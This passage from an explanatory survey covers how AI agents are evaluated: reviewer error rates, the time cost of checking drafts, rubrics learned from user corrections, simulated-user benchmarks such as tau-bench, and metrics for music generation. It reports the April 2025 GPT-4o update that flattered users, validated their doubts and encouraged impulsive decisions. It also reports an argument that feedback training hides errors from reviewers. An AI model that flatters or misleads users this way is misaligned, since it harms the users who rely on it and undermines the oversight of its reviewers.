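The average time is 45 minutes at *p* = 50%, 21 minutes at 90%, and 15 minutes with a perfect agent. A user who keeps requesting new drafts until one is good needs 15/*p* minutes on average, or 30 minutes at *p* = 50%. The break-even point is still 25%, and below it retrying takes longer on average than giving up after one attempt.

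Patwardhan and colleagues did this calculation for GDPval, counting the model's running time instead of prompting. A professional took an average of 404 minutes to do a task, costing $361 in wages, and an expert took 109 minutes to review a deliverable, costing $86. The professionals estimated their own times and other experts checked the estimates, while software timed the reviews. In the table, a figure above 1 means the agent saves time or money.

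| Model | Drafts that beat the professional's | Speed with no review | Speed, one attempt | Speed, repeated attempts | Cost, one attempt | Cost, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

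GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, so its break-even point was (4.5 + 109)/404 = 28%. GPT-4o's break-even point was nearly the same, but GPT-4o fell far below it, so using it slowed the work and retrying slowed it further.

These estimates are pessimistic in assuming that the professional discards every draft that doesn't beat their own work and starts over. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) varies the time needed to fix a failed draft from zero to the time a full redo takes, which puts GPT-5's speedup between 1.12 and 3.56. Better drafts wouldn't raise the upper limit, because someone still has to spend 109 minutes reviewing each one.

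A more realistic figure probably lies between the two. When other experts re-rated the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, they most often called them acceptable but subpar, and rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If only that 29% needed redoing, or about 18% of all drafts, GPT-5 would make the work about 2.2 times faster. Even a better model, with the later win rate of 70.9%, would give a speedup of only about 1.75 under the original one-attempt formula, assuming the same running and review times.

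On short tasks, reviewing an AI's output can take as much time as the AI saves. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that clinicians at NYU saved about 20 seconds per reply. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing a draft may take doctors longer than writing the reply themselves, based on a study of 146,000 conversations with patients at a rural health system.

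### When the reviewer makes mistakes

The formula also assumes the reviewer is always right. Suppose 60% of drafts are good, and that the reviewer accepts 95% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Out of 100 drafts, the reviewer accepts 57 good and 12 bad. So 12 of the 69 accepted drafts, about 17%, are bad.

For the 60-minute task, these reviewer errors change both the time and the quality of the results. In the table, work done by hand always counts as good.

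| Way of working | Average time | Bad results per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 60 minutes | 0 |
| Agent, perfect reviewer | 39 minutes | 0 |
| Agent, reviewer who makes errors | 33.6 minutes | 12 |
| Agent, no review | 5 minutes | 40 |

The reviewer who makes errors appears more productive than the perfect one, because accepting a bad draft is quicker than redoing it. Lijo therefore argues that claims of time saved should include the number of extra errors let through, and proposes calculating a break-even time per error. Here, using the agent saves 26.4 minutes and lets through 0.12 bad results per task, so the break-even time is 26.4/0.12 = 220 minutes. If a bad result takes longer than that to sort out later, the manager would have saved time by doing the work by hand.

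When a user accepts AI output without reviewing it, someone else often has to check it. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as moving work to the recipient, who had to verify or redo what the sender had not reviewed. The sender's log would show a quick acceptance but not the recipient's extra work.

It would be natural to expect fewer errors from a better agent, but Lijo's model of checking gives a different result. Suppose that finding a mistake takes 5 minutes of checking on average and repairing it takes 10, while a mistake that gets through costs 600 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 5/(600 − 10) = 0.85% of drafts contain a mistake. Above that rate, the best time to spend on checking is

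5 × ln(*q*/0.0085) minutes,

where *q* is the share of drafts with a mistake. With *q* = 10%, that is about 12 minutes, and with *q* = 1% it is less than one. In both cases, mistakes get through in 0.85% of drafts, because the user of the better agent checks less. The better agent saves time, but the accepted work doesn't improve until *q* falls below 0.85%. To establish that an agent is that reliable, someone would have to check about 350 drafts and find no mistakes.

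The model also predicts that people who trust an agent too much work faster and let more errors through. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which could look up nine figures in each financial brief. When the reviewer was told that 3% of the drafts were wrong, although 30% were, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of the 40 briefs. When it was told the true rate, no wrong figures survived. But the reviewer nearly always checked everything or nothing, instead of adjusting gradually as the model predicts, and people may behave differently from both the reviewer and the model.

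### How many errors people catch

There is little direct evidence on how well people catch errors, and it is discouraging. In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. They then checked whether the physicians' edits had removed the errors (PCMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). All but one physician sent at least one reply with an error still in it (Medical Economics). If every physician had the same chance of catching each error, one in 20 catching all four would imply a catch rate of about 47%, since 0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05. With so few physicians, the rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 70%.

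*EduPanel* (2026) gives a similar figure for a very different kind of work. Experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. A reviewer with the same overall rates would accept 90% of good drafts and 56% of bad ones, so in the earlier calculation, about 29% of the accepted work would be bad.

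The experts also revised their own ratings about as often after seeing a wrong AI rating (21%) as after a correct one (17%). So some of them noticed an error and did nothing about it, which would look like acceptance in a real session.

An experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Lijo reanalyzes, measured time as well as errors. Management consultants worked on a business problem that the researchers chose because GPT-4 handled it badly.

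| Consultants | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 with an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

The consultants who received advice on prompting were the fastest and did worst. By Lijo's measure, GPT-4 was worth using on this problem only if a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes to correct. The experiment doesn't show whether the consultants trusted the model too much or just had little reason to check, since no client was going to act on their answers. GPT-4 is an old model, and the researchers chose the problem so that it would get the answer wrong, so the error rates don't apply to current agents. But consultants may still fail to notice when a current agent is wrong.

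For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they did so at least sometimes. But people who check can still miss errors, as nearly all of the physicians did when they reviewed drafts.

Some errors are also nearly impossible to find by reading the draft. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this point about legal work. A lawyer can look up a citation to see whether the agent invented it, but if the agent has missed a controlling precedent, nothing in the document shows the omission. The lawyer has to repeat the research to find it, which removes most of the time saved.

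### Knowledge that only the user has

Despite these error rates, a user can judge work by facts that no test author had, which none of the automatic checks so far could do. The manager, for example, knew that the deck's audience had changed and that a contract had been misbooked. Something similar seems to be common in programming, where the most common reason for interrupting Claude Code, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

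Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much this kind of information helps by asking a model to improve an unsatisfactory answer, either with or without the user's feedback. They used only feedback that should apply to anyone with the same question, which excluded requests like the vegan one. An AI judge then decided whether the new answer had fixed the problem.

| Model and data | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
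|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real conversations | 26% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, deliberately spoiled answers | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, deliberately spoiled answers | 42.7% | 77.9% |

The results for real conversations are rough because the judge agreed poorly with human annotators (kappa of 0.24). On the spoiled answers, where the researchers knew exactly what was wrong, kappa was 0.81 and feedback still helped. Most of these answers were to hard technical questions, and the feedback came from a model.

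They then took the cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, and had a stronger AI judge compare the two answers without seeing the feedback. The judge preferred the fixed answer only 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash's answers to real conversations, and 54.6% of the time for the spoiled answers. So an AI judge can easily miss an improvement the user asked for, even when the same improvement would help other people.

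This may partly explain why earlier attempts to learn from such feedback had disappointing results. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found feedback in more than half of users' later messages in long conversations, but reported mixed results from training on it. But biased judges can't fully explain these results if about half of all feedback doesn't help other users.

### Rubrics that grow out of corrections

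A correction is more useful if the user doesn't have to repeat it. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns users' corrections into a rubric (*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*). They recruited 15 doctoral students in computer science to write abstracts for research papers and 15 people with data analysis experience to make charts. Each person did 20 tasks with an agent, 600 in total.

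The agent begins with a plan and a list of criteria that a language model wrote from the request. The user can send messages, change the plan, edit the text or drag parts of the chart, and overrule the marks on the rubric. After each round, a language model reads what the user did and updates the criteria. If the user drags a legend off the bars it was covering, the updated criteria might require that the legend cover no data. The session ends when the user makes no further changes.

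Wang and colleagues then scored the agents' first drafts against both the original kind of rubric, written by a model alone, and the rubrics expanded during the sessions.

| Rubric | Abstracts, criteria met | Charts, criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a language model from the request | 98.3% | 88.7% |
| Updated from the user's corrections | 82.3% | 66.4% |

The abstracts scored almost perfectly on the first rubric, yet the users went on to change them, so the lower scores are closer to the users' opinions. But these scores don't prove that the drafts were that much worse, because some of the new criteria come from wishes the user developed along the way. A first draft fails those criteria even if it did everything the request asked for.

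Wang and colleagues found that 67.9% of the criteria for abstracts and 70.7% of those for charts were shared among users. They counted a criterion as shared if it also appeared in more than 60% of the other users' rubrics for the same task. A benchmark could reuse the shared criteria for other people, while the rest belong in one user's settings.

The system also used the sessions to improve the agent in two ways. It saved notes such as "the figure title should be bold" and gave them to the agent with the next task. Separately, it trained the model to prefer the final version of a deliverable over its own first draft. First drafts of charts met 86.9% of the criteria with saved notes and 77.0% without adaptation. For abstracts, the rates were 85.4% and 81.7%. Training gave similar gains. On 30 new tasks of each kind, the improvements were 2 to 5 percentage points.

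The agent learned more from users' edits and other actions than from their messages. Learning from messages alone raised its score on charts from 66.4% to 68.0%, while learning from edits and other actions as well raised it to 75.6%. Users may find it easier to move a label than to explain where it should go. The agents learned conventions of form and terminology fairly well, but picked up less than half of what users taught them about how to frame a problem or suit the text to its context. The sales manager's knowledge of the board is probably of this harder kind.

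### The flattering model of April 2025

A model can learn much less from simple approval than from an edit. A thumbs-up shows that the user liked an answer but not why, and training on it can teach the model to please users.

OpenAI ran into this with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It finished releasing the update on April 25. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Two days later OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version.

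The update's automatic evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery. It relied on the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The update combined several changes, and OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. OpenAI didn't report the effect of the ratings separately, but they probably contributed, since people tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

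*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the same danger for AI systems that do research. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to reviewers, so the errors that remain are disproportionately the ones reviewers miss. The paper does not measure this effect, but its argument gives a reason to doubt that the physicians and experts would catch as large a share of errors from an agent trained on their approval. Their catch rates could fall even as the agent made fewer errors overall.

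OpenAI responded by letting concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when user tests look good. In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. For the sales deck, that would mean asking the manager again after the board meeting, when somebody may have noticed a wrong figure. Even then, a deck that told the board what it wanted to hear might get a good rating.

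## Simulated users as a substitute for people

A developer who wants to test an agent in thousands of conversations can't hire a sales manager for each one, but a language model can play the manager. This simulated user gets a goal and a manner of speaking, both hidden from the agent. When the conversation ends, a verifier scores the result, usually with a state check. Unlike a real manager, a simulated one can repeat the session with no memory of earlier drafts.

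### A water bottle, a pet bed and an office chair

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to customer service, with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. It came from Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents.

In one shop task, the simulated user plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only make the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The instruction also describes her as in debt, sad and very brief.

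1. The software loads a database of customers, products and orders. The agent gets tools for reading and changing it, along with the shop's written policy.
2. The simulated Mei makes a request. She sees the agent's messages but not what it does in the database.
3. The agent identifies her, finds the order and asks what she wants. The policy allows only one return or exchange per order, so the agent has to explain this and work out both amounts.
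4. The agent returns the bottle, which saves more.
5. When Mei ends the conversation, a program compares the database with the expected one and searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64", the two amounts in dollars.

The agent passes only if the database and the messages are both right. An agent that returned the bottle without asking Mei to confirm would break the policy but still pass.

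This check works because Mei's instruction leaves only one correct outcome. To find ambiguous instructions, Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times and examined the tasks that agents often failed. Mei can reveal her preferences gradually, but she can't decide halfway through that she likes the old chair. Her goal is fixed in advance, as in a single-instruction task, but the agent has to find out what it is.

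### Succeeding every time

The best model in 2024, GPT-4o, completed 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. An average like this doesn't show whether the agent would handle the same request correctly for the next customer, so Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. If an agent has an 80% chance on every attempt, its chance of succeeding four times out of four is

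0.8⁴ ≈ 41%.

The chance that at least one of the four attempts succeeds is much higher, 1 − 0.2⁴ = 99.8%. That figure is useful in programming, where tests can pick out the attempt that worked, but a customer gets only one attempt.

To estimate pass^k, testers run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and calculate what share of all possible groups of *k* attempts contains only successes:

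pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. A task with six successes in eight attempts contributes 15/70 = 21% to pass^4.

The 41% in the example assumes that every task is equally hard. If the agent always solved 80% of the tasks and never solved the others, its average and its pass^4 would both be 80%. GPT-4o was somewhere between these extremes. If the shop tasks had been equally hard, its chance of eight successes in a row would have been 0.612⁸, or 2%, but the measured figure was about 25%. So it handled some requests reliably, and a shop that could identify those requests could safely give them to it.

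### Customers who have to do something themselves

In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the simulated customer of a phone company talks to the agent and also operates a simulated phone. The agent can't control the phone, so if airplane mode is on, it has to talk the customer through turning it off. Barres and colleagues compared this with a version in which the agent received a written summary of the problem and controlled the phone itself. Having to guide a customer lowered the success rate by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini, a weakness that a test with a single instruction would not have shown.

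Barres and colleagues also had two reviewers look for the simulated users' own mistakes in each of a sample of conversations.

| Setting | Conversations with a simulator error | Conversations with an error that made the task impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 47% | 13% |
| Shop | 40% | 12% |
| Phone company | 16% | 6% |

At the shop simulator's error rate, even a perfect agent would succeed only 88% of the time. If the errors were random, its pass^4 would be 0.88⁴, or 60%, so a reliable agent can look unreliable on this measure. The shop figure comes from only 50 conversations, but it is a good reason to read some failed conversations before blaming the agent. The phone simulator made fewer errors, probably because it could read the signal strength off the phone instead of making it up.

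The newest version, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), adds a bank. The agent must search 698 documents for the bank's rules and even for the names of some of the tools it needs. The simulated customer follows conditional rules at important moments. For example, if the agent freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, the customer mentions finding one in a jacket pocket. At launch, the best success rate was 25.5% for a single attempt and 13.4% for succeeding in all four of four attempts. Agents that received the right documents at the start still reached only 39.7%, so finding the rules was only part of the problem.

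Scores have since doubled. Qwen3.8 Max leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, and two other models are within a point of it. Artificial Analysis replaced the banking test in its main index in September, so the leaderboard may lack some of the newest models.

Sierra's *τ³-Bench* also includes phone calls, in which simulated callers have accents, interrupt and call from noisy cafés. When the benchmark launched, voice agents completed 26% to 38% of tasks under these conditions, compared with about 85% for the best text agents. Agents often misheard a name or email address and could not identify the caller, so the rest of the task failed.

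### Working on the same document

Customer service requests have a correct outcome that can be checked in a database. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) covers more open-ended work, in which a person and an agent plan a trip, write the related-work section of a research paper or analyze a table of data. Both can edit the shared document without having to take turns. In the simulated version, a language model plays the person and receives hidden preferences and background knowledge about the task.

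Besides the quality of the result, Shao and colleagues score whether the pair finishes at all, how satisfied the person is, and how evenly the two share the initiative. For the last of these, a language model marks the messages that move the work forward. If *p* is the agent's share of those messages, the score is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

An even split of initiative scores 1, an 80/20 split scores 0.72, and a session in which only one side takes it scores 0. A higher score isn't always better, since some users would rather have the agent do most of the work.

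The same kind of agent, running on GPT-4o, worked with simulated users and with 99 real people. It finished 73.5% of the travel plans with simulated users and all of them with real people, who made sure that the work got done. The simulated sessions were limited to 30 steps and used different trips, so the gap is only a rough guide. Communication problems, such as the agent not reporting what it had done, were the most common failures in both settings, and the frequencies of different errors had a rank correlation of 0.80. A developer could therefore learn a lot about the agent's faults from the simulated sessions, even though they understated its completion rate with real people.

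Real users preferred the joint result to what an agent had made alone for 86% of travel plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of related-work sections. They were least satisfied with the process of writing related work, where many had firm views on how to organize the papers and had to direct the agent step by step.

### People and simulators on the same tasks

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in all 165 original τ-bench tasks, and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The agent was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

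The messages help to explain the difference.

| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o as simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A person might write only that they need help with a return, while a simulator typically gives a full name, an email address and an order number in its first message, which leaves the agent less to find out. Simulators also complain less when something goes wrong. Zhou and colleagues classified the messages largely by matching words and patterns, so the shares are approximate, but the method is unlikely to explain differences as large as those in length and politeness.

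Better models are not necessarily better simulators. On an index from 0 to 100 that combines behavior, success rates and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Four models that developers trained to imitate people or users all scored below 68, and one of them sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. In a small trial, a prompt that asked for more human behavior, based on the study's findings, brought some habits closer to people's but lowered the overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

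Zhou and colleagues also asked the participants whether the agent had succeeded. They said yes in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check and in about 67% of those that passed, so the check had almost no relation to their opinion. This doesn't prove that the check was wrong, because a customer can't see that the agent changed the wrong order and may count a correctly refused refund as a failure. But a company that used only the check would learn very little about whether its customers were happy. Simulated users' ratings wouldn't solve this problem, since GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations much more favorably than people did, especially on how human the agent seemed.

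The choice of simulator can matter as much as the choice of agent. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on the shop tasks and changed only the simulated user. The success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so two developers using different simulators could report scores about nine points apart for the same agent.

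Seshadri and colleagues then gave 18 of the tasks to people in four countries. They had picked the tasks so that the agent's success rate with a simulated user averaged 50%. With US participants, it averaged 45.2%. The differences were larger when tasks were grouped by their simulated success rate. On tasks where the agent had failed all five simulated attempts, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time, and on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated attempts, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time. Some of the difference is chance, because an agent with a 20% chance of success will fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

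The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those by speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. All the groups drew from the same 18 tasks, so chance in picking the tasks can't explain these differences. Results with simulated users also matched those of AAVE speakers less closely at every age. A company that tested only with a standard simulated user would probably not notice that its agent served some customers much worse.

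### Patients who leave things out

A medical study by Bean and colleagues shows how much a chatbot's performance can depend on what users say. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. According to Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, three chatbots working without human participants identified the condition in 94.9% of cases and the right action, such as calling an ambulance, in 56.3%. The researchers then had 1,298 people in Britain play the patients, some using a chatbot and others using whatever they normally would. Those with a chatbot identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than the other group.

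The chatbots in this study gave advice and the participants made the final decision, so it did not test agents. It is still relevant to simulated users because the same models did much worse when the information had to pass through a person. Participants often didn't know what information the chatbot needed and found it hard to separate good advice from bad in the replies, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). One participant who described the "worst headache ever" was told to go to the hospital, while another with the same symptoms called the headache "terrible" and was advised to lie down in a dark room. A simulated patient that recites the whole scenario would avoid this problem, and the test would come close to measuring the chatbot alone.

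CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* points out that the models in the study are no longer current. The participants were also describing invented illnesses. About half of the mistakes appeared to come from the users, and newer models might prevent some of these by asking about symptoms the users left out.

### What fits in the instructions

Simulated users are most useful for testing what someone can write down in advance. For the sales deck, the instructions could describe the misbooked contract but tell the simulated manager to mention it only if the agent asks about the figure, which would test whether the agent notices missing information. Simulated users can test policy limits equally well. A simulated customer can keep asking for a forbidden refund, and the database will show whether the agent gave in. The score may still be too high if real customers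 are vaguer or more persistent.

Preferences that change in response to the work are much harder to simulate. The instructions can have the simulated manager change the audience from the sales team to the board after the second draft, which tests whether the agent can adapt. The real manager, however, asked for a slide on the north because of something in the first draft. A language model can also react to a draft, but its reaction isn't evidence of what this manager would have wanted, and the verifier has no reference for a preference that didn't exist when the test began.

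Simulated users imitate fatigue only crudely. Sierra's simulated callers have a patience setting, but the developer has to choose its value, and nobody knows the right value for a tired manager at six in the evening. A simulated customer also loses no money when the agent returns the wrong item. The participants in the shop and medical studies were playing roles and had no real stakes either, so those comparisons can't show how people behave with their own money or symptoms.

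Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. For an agent that makes sales decks, those people should include some managers who have to present the decks.

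## Music: technical requirements and listeners' judgement

Music contains much less that somebody can look up than a sales deck, which has figures to check. Suppose a film editor asks an agent for a cue, a piece of music written for one scene. It should last 90 seconds at 120 beats per minute, in 4/4 time and D minor, at a set loudness, with a build at 45 seconds. The editor wants a finished mix and a separate file for each instrument.

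### What code can check in a 90-second cue

For loudness, the editor might ask for −16 LUFS with no peak above −1 dBTP. LUFS measures average loudness roughly as people hear it, and dBTP measures the highest peak relative to the maximum level a digital file can hold. According to *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026), Artificial Analysis adjusts tracks toward these levels before asking people to compare them. This is presumably to keep people from voting for a track just because it is louder.

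The length in beats and bars is simple arithmetic:

90 × 120 / 60 = 180 beats, and 180 / 4 = 45 bars.

The build at 45 seconds falls in the middle of bar 23, after 90 beats, or 22.5 bars. Most composers would rather start a build at a bar line, at 44 or 46 seconds, so a verifier with a tolerance of half a second would wrongly reject either choice.

| Requirement | What a program can do | How it can go wrong |
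|---|---|---|
| 180 beats, 45 bars | Count them in a MIDI file, or estimate the beat from the audio | An estimate from audio may come out at half or double the tempo |
| D minor | Compare the notes with the scale | F major has the same seven notes |
| Loudness and peaks | Measure both | Rarely |
| Separate instrument files | Open them, compare their lengths and add them up to see if they give the mix | Effects applied to the whole mix make the sum differ |
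| Build at 45 seconds | Look for more volume, notes or instruments | Turning up the volume is enough to pass |

A composer can also build tension through harmony while the volume stays level, and a loudness check would reject that cue. An editor would usually hear the build at once, though editors might disagree about a subtle one. No measurement in the table shows whether the cue suits the scene or the melody is any good.

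Twelve-tone music is about the best case for checking by rule. The composer puts the twelve notes of the octave in a fixed order, called a row, and builds the piece from that row, which can also be used backward, upside down or from another starting note. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Twelve-Tone Composition*, built an agent in which a language model proposes notes and a program checks them against the row. If two voices would sound the same note at once, the program first tries to shorten or move one of them. If that fails, the model rewrites the passage, and as a last resort the program drops the note.

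Across 40 tasks and four models, the share of runs that delivered a piece passing the final check rose from 13.3% to 48.1%. In the other 51.9%, the agent reported failure. A model that only tries to obey the rules can write a few long chords and nearly empty bars. Even an empty score would satisfy the core rules, so Dai and colleagues separately measure how much of the requested music is present. Five experts who didn't know which version was which tended to prefer the checked pieces to the model's raw output. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because there were only five judges.

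### Distances between sets of recordings

For most other music there is no such rulebook, so developers use proxy measures. The default for years was the Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), which compares a set of generated recordings with a reference set of real ones. A neural network turns each recording into a list of numbers. For each set, the program computes the average list *m* and a table *C* of how the numbers vary together. The distance is

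FAD = |*m*₁ − *m*₂|² + trace(*C*₁ + *C*₂ − 2(*C*₁*C*₂)^½).

The first term compares the averages and the second compares the spread. The result is one number for the whole set, and a lower number means the set is closer to the reference set. In its usual form, FAD therefore can't score the editor's single cue. Gui, Gamper and colleagues (2023) proposed a version for single songs in *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation*. They also showed that the score depends on the number of recordings, the network and the reference set.

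*Fréchet Audio Distance* (Kilgour, Zuluaga and colleagues, 2018) presents a measure, FAD, designed to evaluate algorithms that clean up damaged recordings. On artificial distortions, FAD had a correlation of 0.52 with listeners' judgements. It does much worse at ranking music generators. In *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (Huang, Novack and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers compared 2,520 pairs of clips from seven generators. FAD put 12 of the 21 possible pairs of generators in the same order as the listeners did, compared with the 10 or 11 expected by chance. This gives a rank correlation of (12 − 9)/21 = 0.14.

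The researchers' own measure, the MAUVE Audio Divergence (MAD), uses a network trained on music and a more flexible comparison of the two sets. It got 17 of the 21 pairings right, for a correlation of 0.62. They call this statistically significant, but the reported p-value is 0.07, and all seven generators are old. Their tests on deliberately spoiled music are a better reason to distrust FAD. When they randomly changed notes and timing but kept the sound clean, FAD's usual network, trained to classify sounds, ordered the results almost at random. A set of cues full of wrong notes could therefore get a good FAD score if the recordings were clean.

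### Agreement between the music and the brief

The CLAP score is meant to be higher when a piece of music matches a text more closely. One network turns the text into a list of numbers, another does the same for a single clip, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

*CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the score is higher for the clip that human experts thought was closer to the prompt. The standard version matched the experts' choice in 62.4% of pairs, and a version trained on music matched it in 70.4%. Experts who judged the benchmark's pairs a second time matched the original verdicts on prompt-following 75.0% of the time. The music version is therefore a decent rough filter for style and instruments. It is much less suited to checking the details of the editor's brief, because one number for the whole clip can't show whether the build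 came at 45 seconds or at 60.

### Models trained on human ratings

A third kind of proxy is trained on people's ratings to predict how they would rate new music. It usually takes one recording, sometimes with its prompt, and outputs one or more scores.

To train such a model, *SongEval* (Yao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings for 2,399 full-length songs in English and Chinese, nearly all AI-generated. Each song had four raters, drawn from sixteen annotators with musical backgrounds. They listened to the whole song and rated it from 1 to 5 on coherence, memorability, natural vocal phrasing, clear structure and overall musicality. Annotators earned $5 per song.

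The resulting predictor's scores had a correlation of about 0.91 with the ratings of songs that were not in its training data. Meta's Audiobox Aesthetics, which was trained on shorter and more varied audio, had correlations of 0.41 to 0.66. But a crude measurement of vocal range had a correlation of 0.70 on the same songs, which suggests that many of the differences were easy to hear, such as whether anybody was really singing.

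A harder test supports this suspicion. *The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026), from a different team than *CMI-RewardBench*, gave 80% of the weight to a set that included songs from six generators missing from the training data. The SongEval predictor's correlation for musicality fell to 0.63, and the best entry reached 0.71. The predictors were particularly poor at recognizing the best songs, with a highest accuracy of 41%, and often scored them too low. An editor with 50 drafts could use such a model to discard the worst 30, but would still need to listen to the rest.

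### Four seconds of listening

Music Arena collects preferences from people who already want to make music. A user writes a prompt and gets two tracks from two unnamed generators (Kim, Chi and colleagues, *Music Arena*, 2025). The site delivers both tracks at the same time, so a fast generator has no advantage, and hides their lengths. The user can prefer either track, call a tie or say both are bad, and then sees which generators made them. Researchers turn the votes into a ranking much like an Elo table.

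These votes come from people with a real request, a clear advantage over paid raters, who judge music made from somebody else's prompt. However, the designers expected the users to skew toward Americans and AI enthusiasts. Users also only have to play four seconds of each track before voting. For the editor's cue, that is two bars out of 45, so a voter could choose without hearing the build. The site records which parts people played, so it is possible to check how common this is.

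Artificial Analysis runs a similar arena with a curated set of prompts. Its *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology* separates instrumental and vocal music and gives a 95% confidence interval for every rating. Developers cite the rankings when they present new models. For example, StepAudio 3 Music ranked fourth among the vocal systems shown in its own technical report. A high ranking is weak evidence that a generator would follow a brief with six requirements.

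### How much listeners agree

*CMI-RewardBench* started with 2,800 Music Arena records and kept 1,340 after removing failed generations, ties and cases where both tracks were bad. The models below were therefore tested only on votes with a clear winner. The benchmark also includes its own comparisons by 31 experts. *TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a test in which two of the researchers judged 30 Music Arena pairs.

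| Who judged | Compared with | Same choice |
|---|---|---|
| First TuneJury researcher | Public votes | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| Second TuneJury researcher | Public votes | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| The two researchers | Each other | 26 of 30 (87%) |
| Experts judging a second time | Original experts, on musicality | 75.2% |
| CMI-RM, a predictor | Original experts, on musicality | 78.2% |
| SongEval predictor | Public votes | 73.9% |
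| TuneJury, a predictor | Public votes | 71.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro as an AI judge | Public votes | 68.9% |

The experts' 75% agreement is close to the 71% among GDPval's experts, so judging music may be no more subjective than judging much office work. The two researchers agreed with each other more than with the public, perhaps because they share a profession, but 30 pairs are far too few to be sure.

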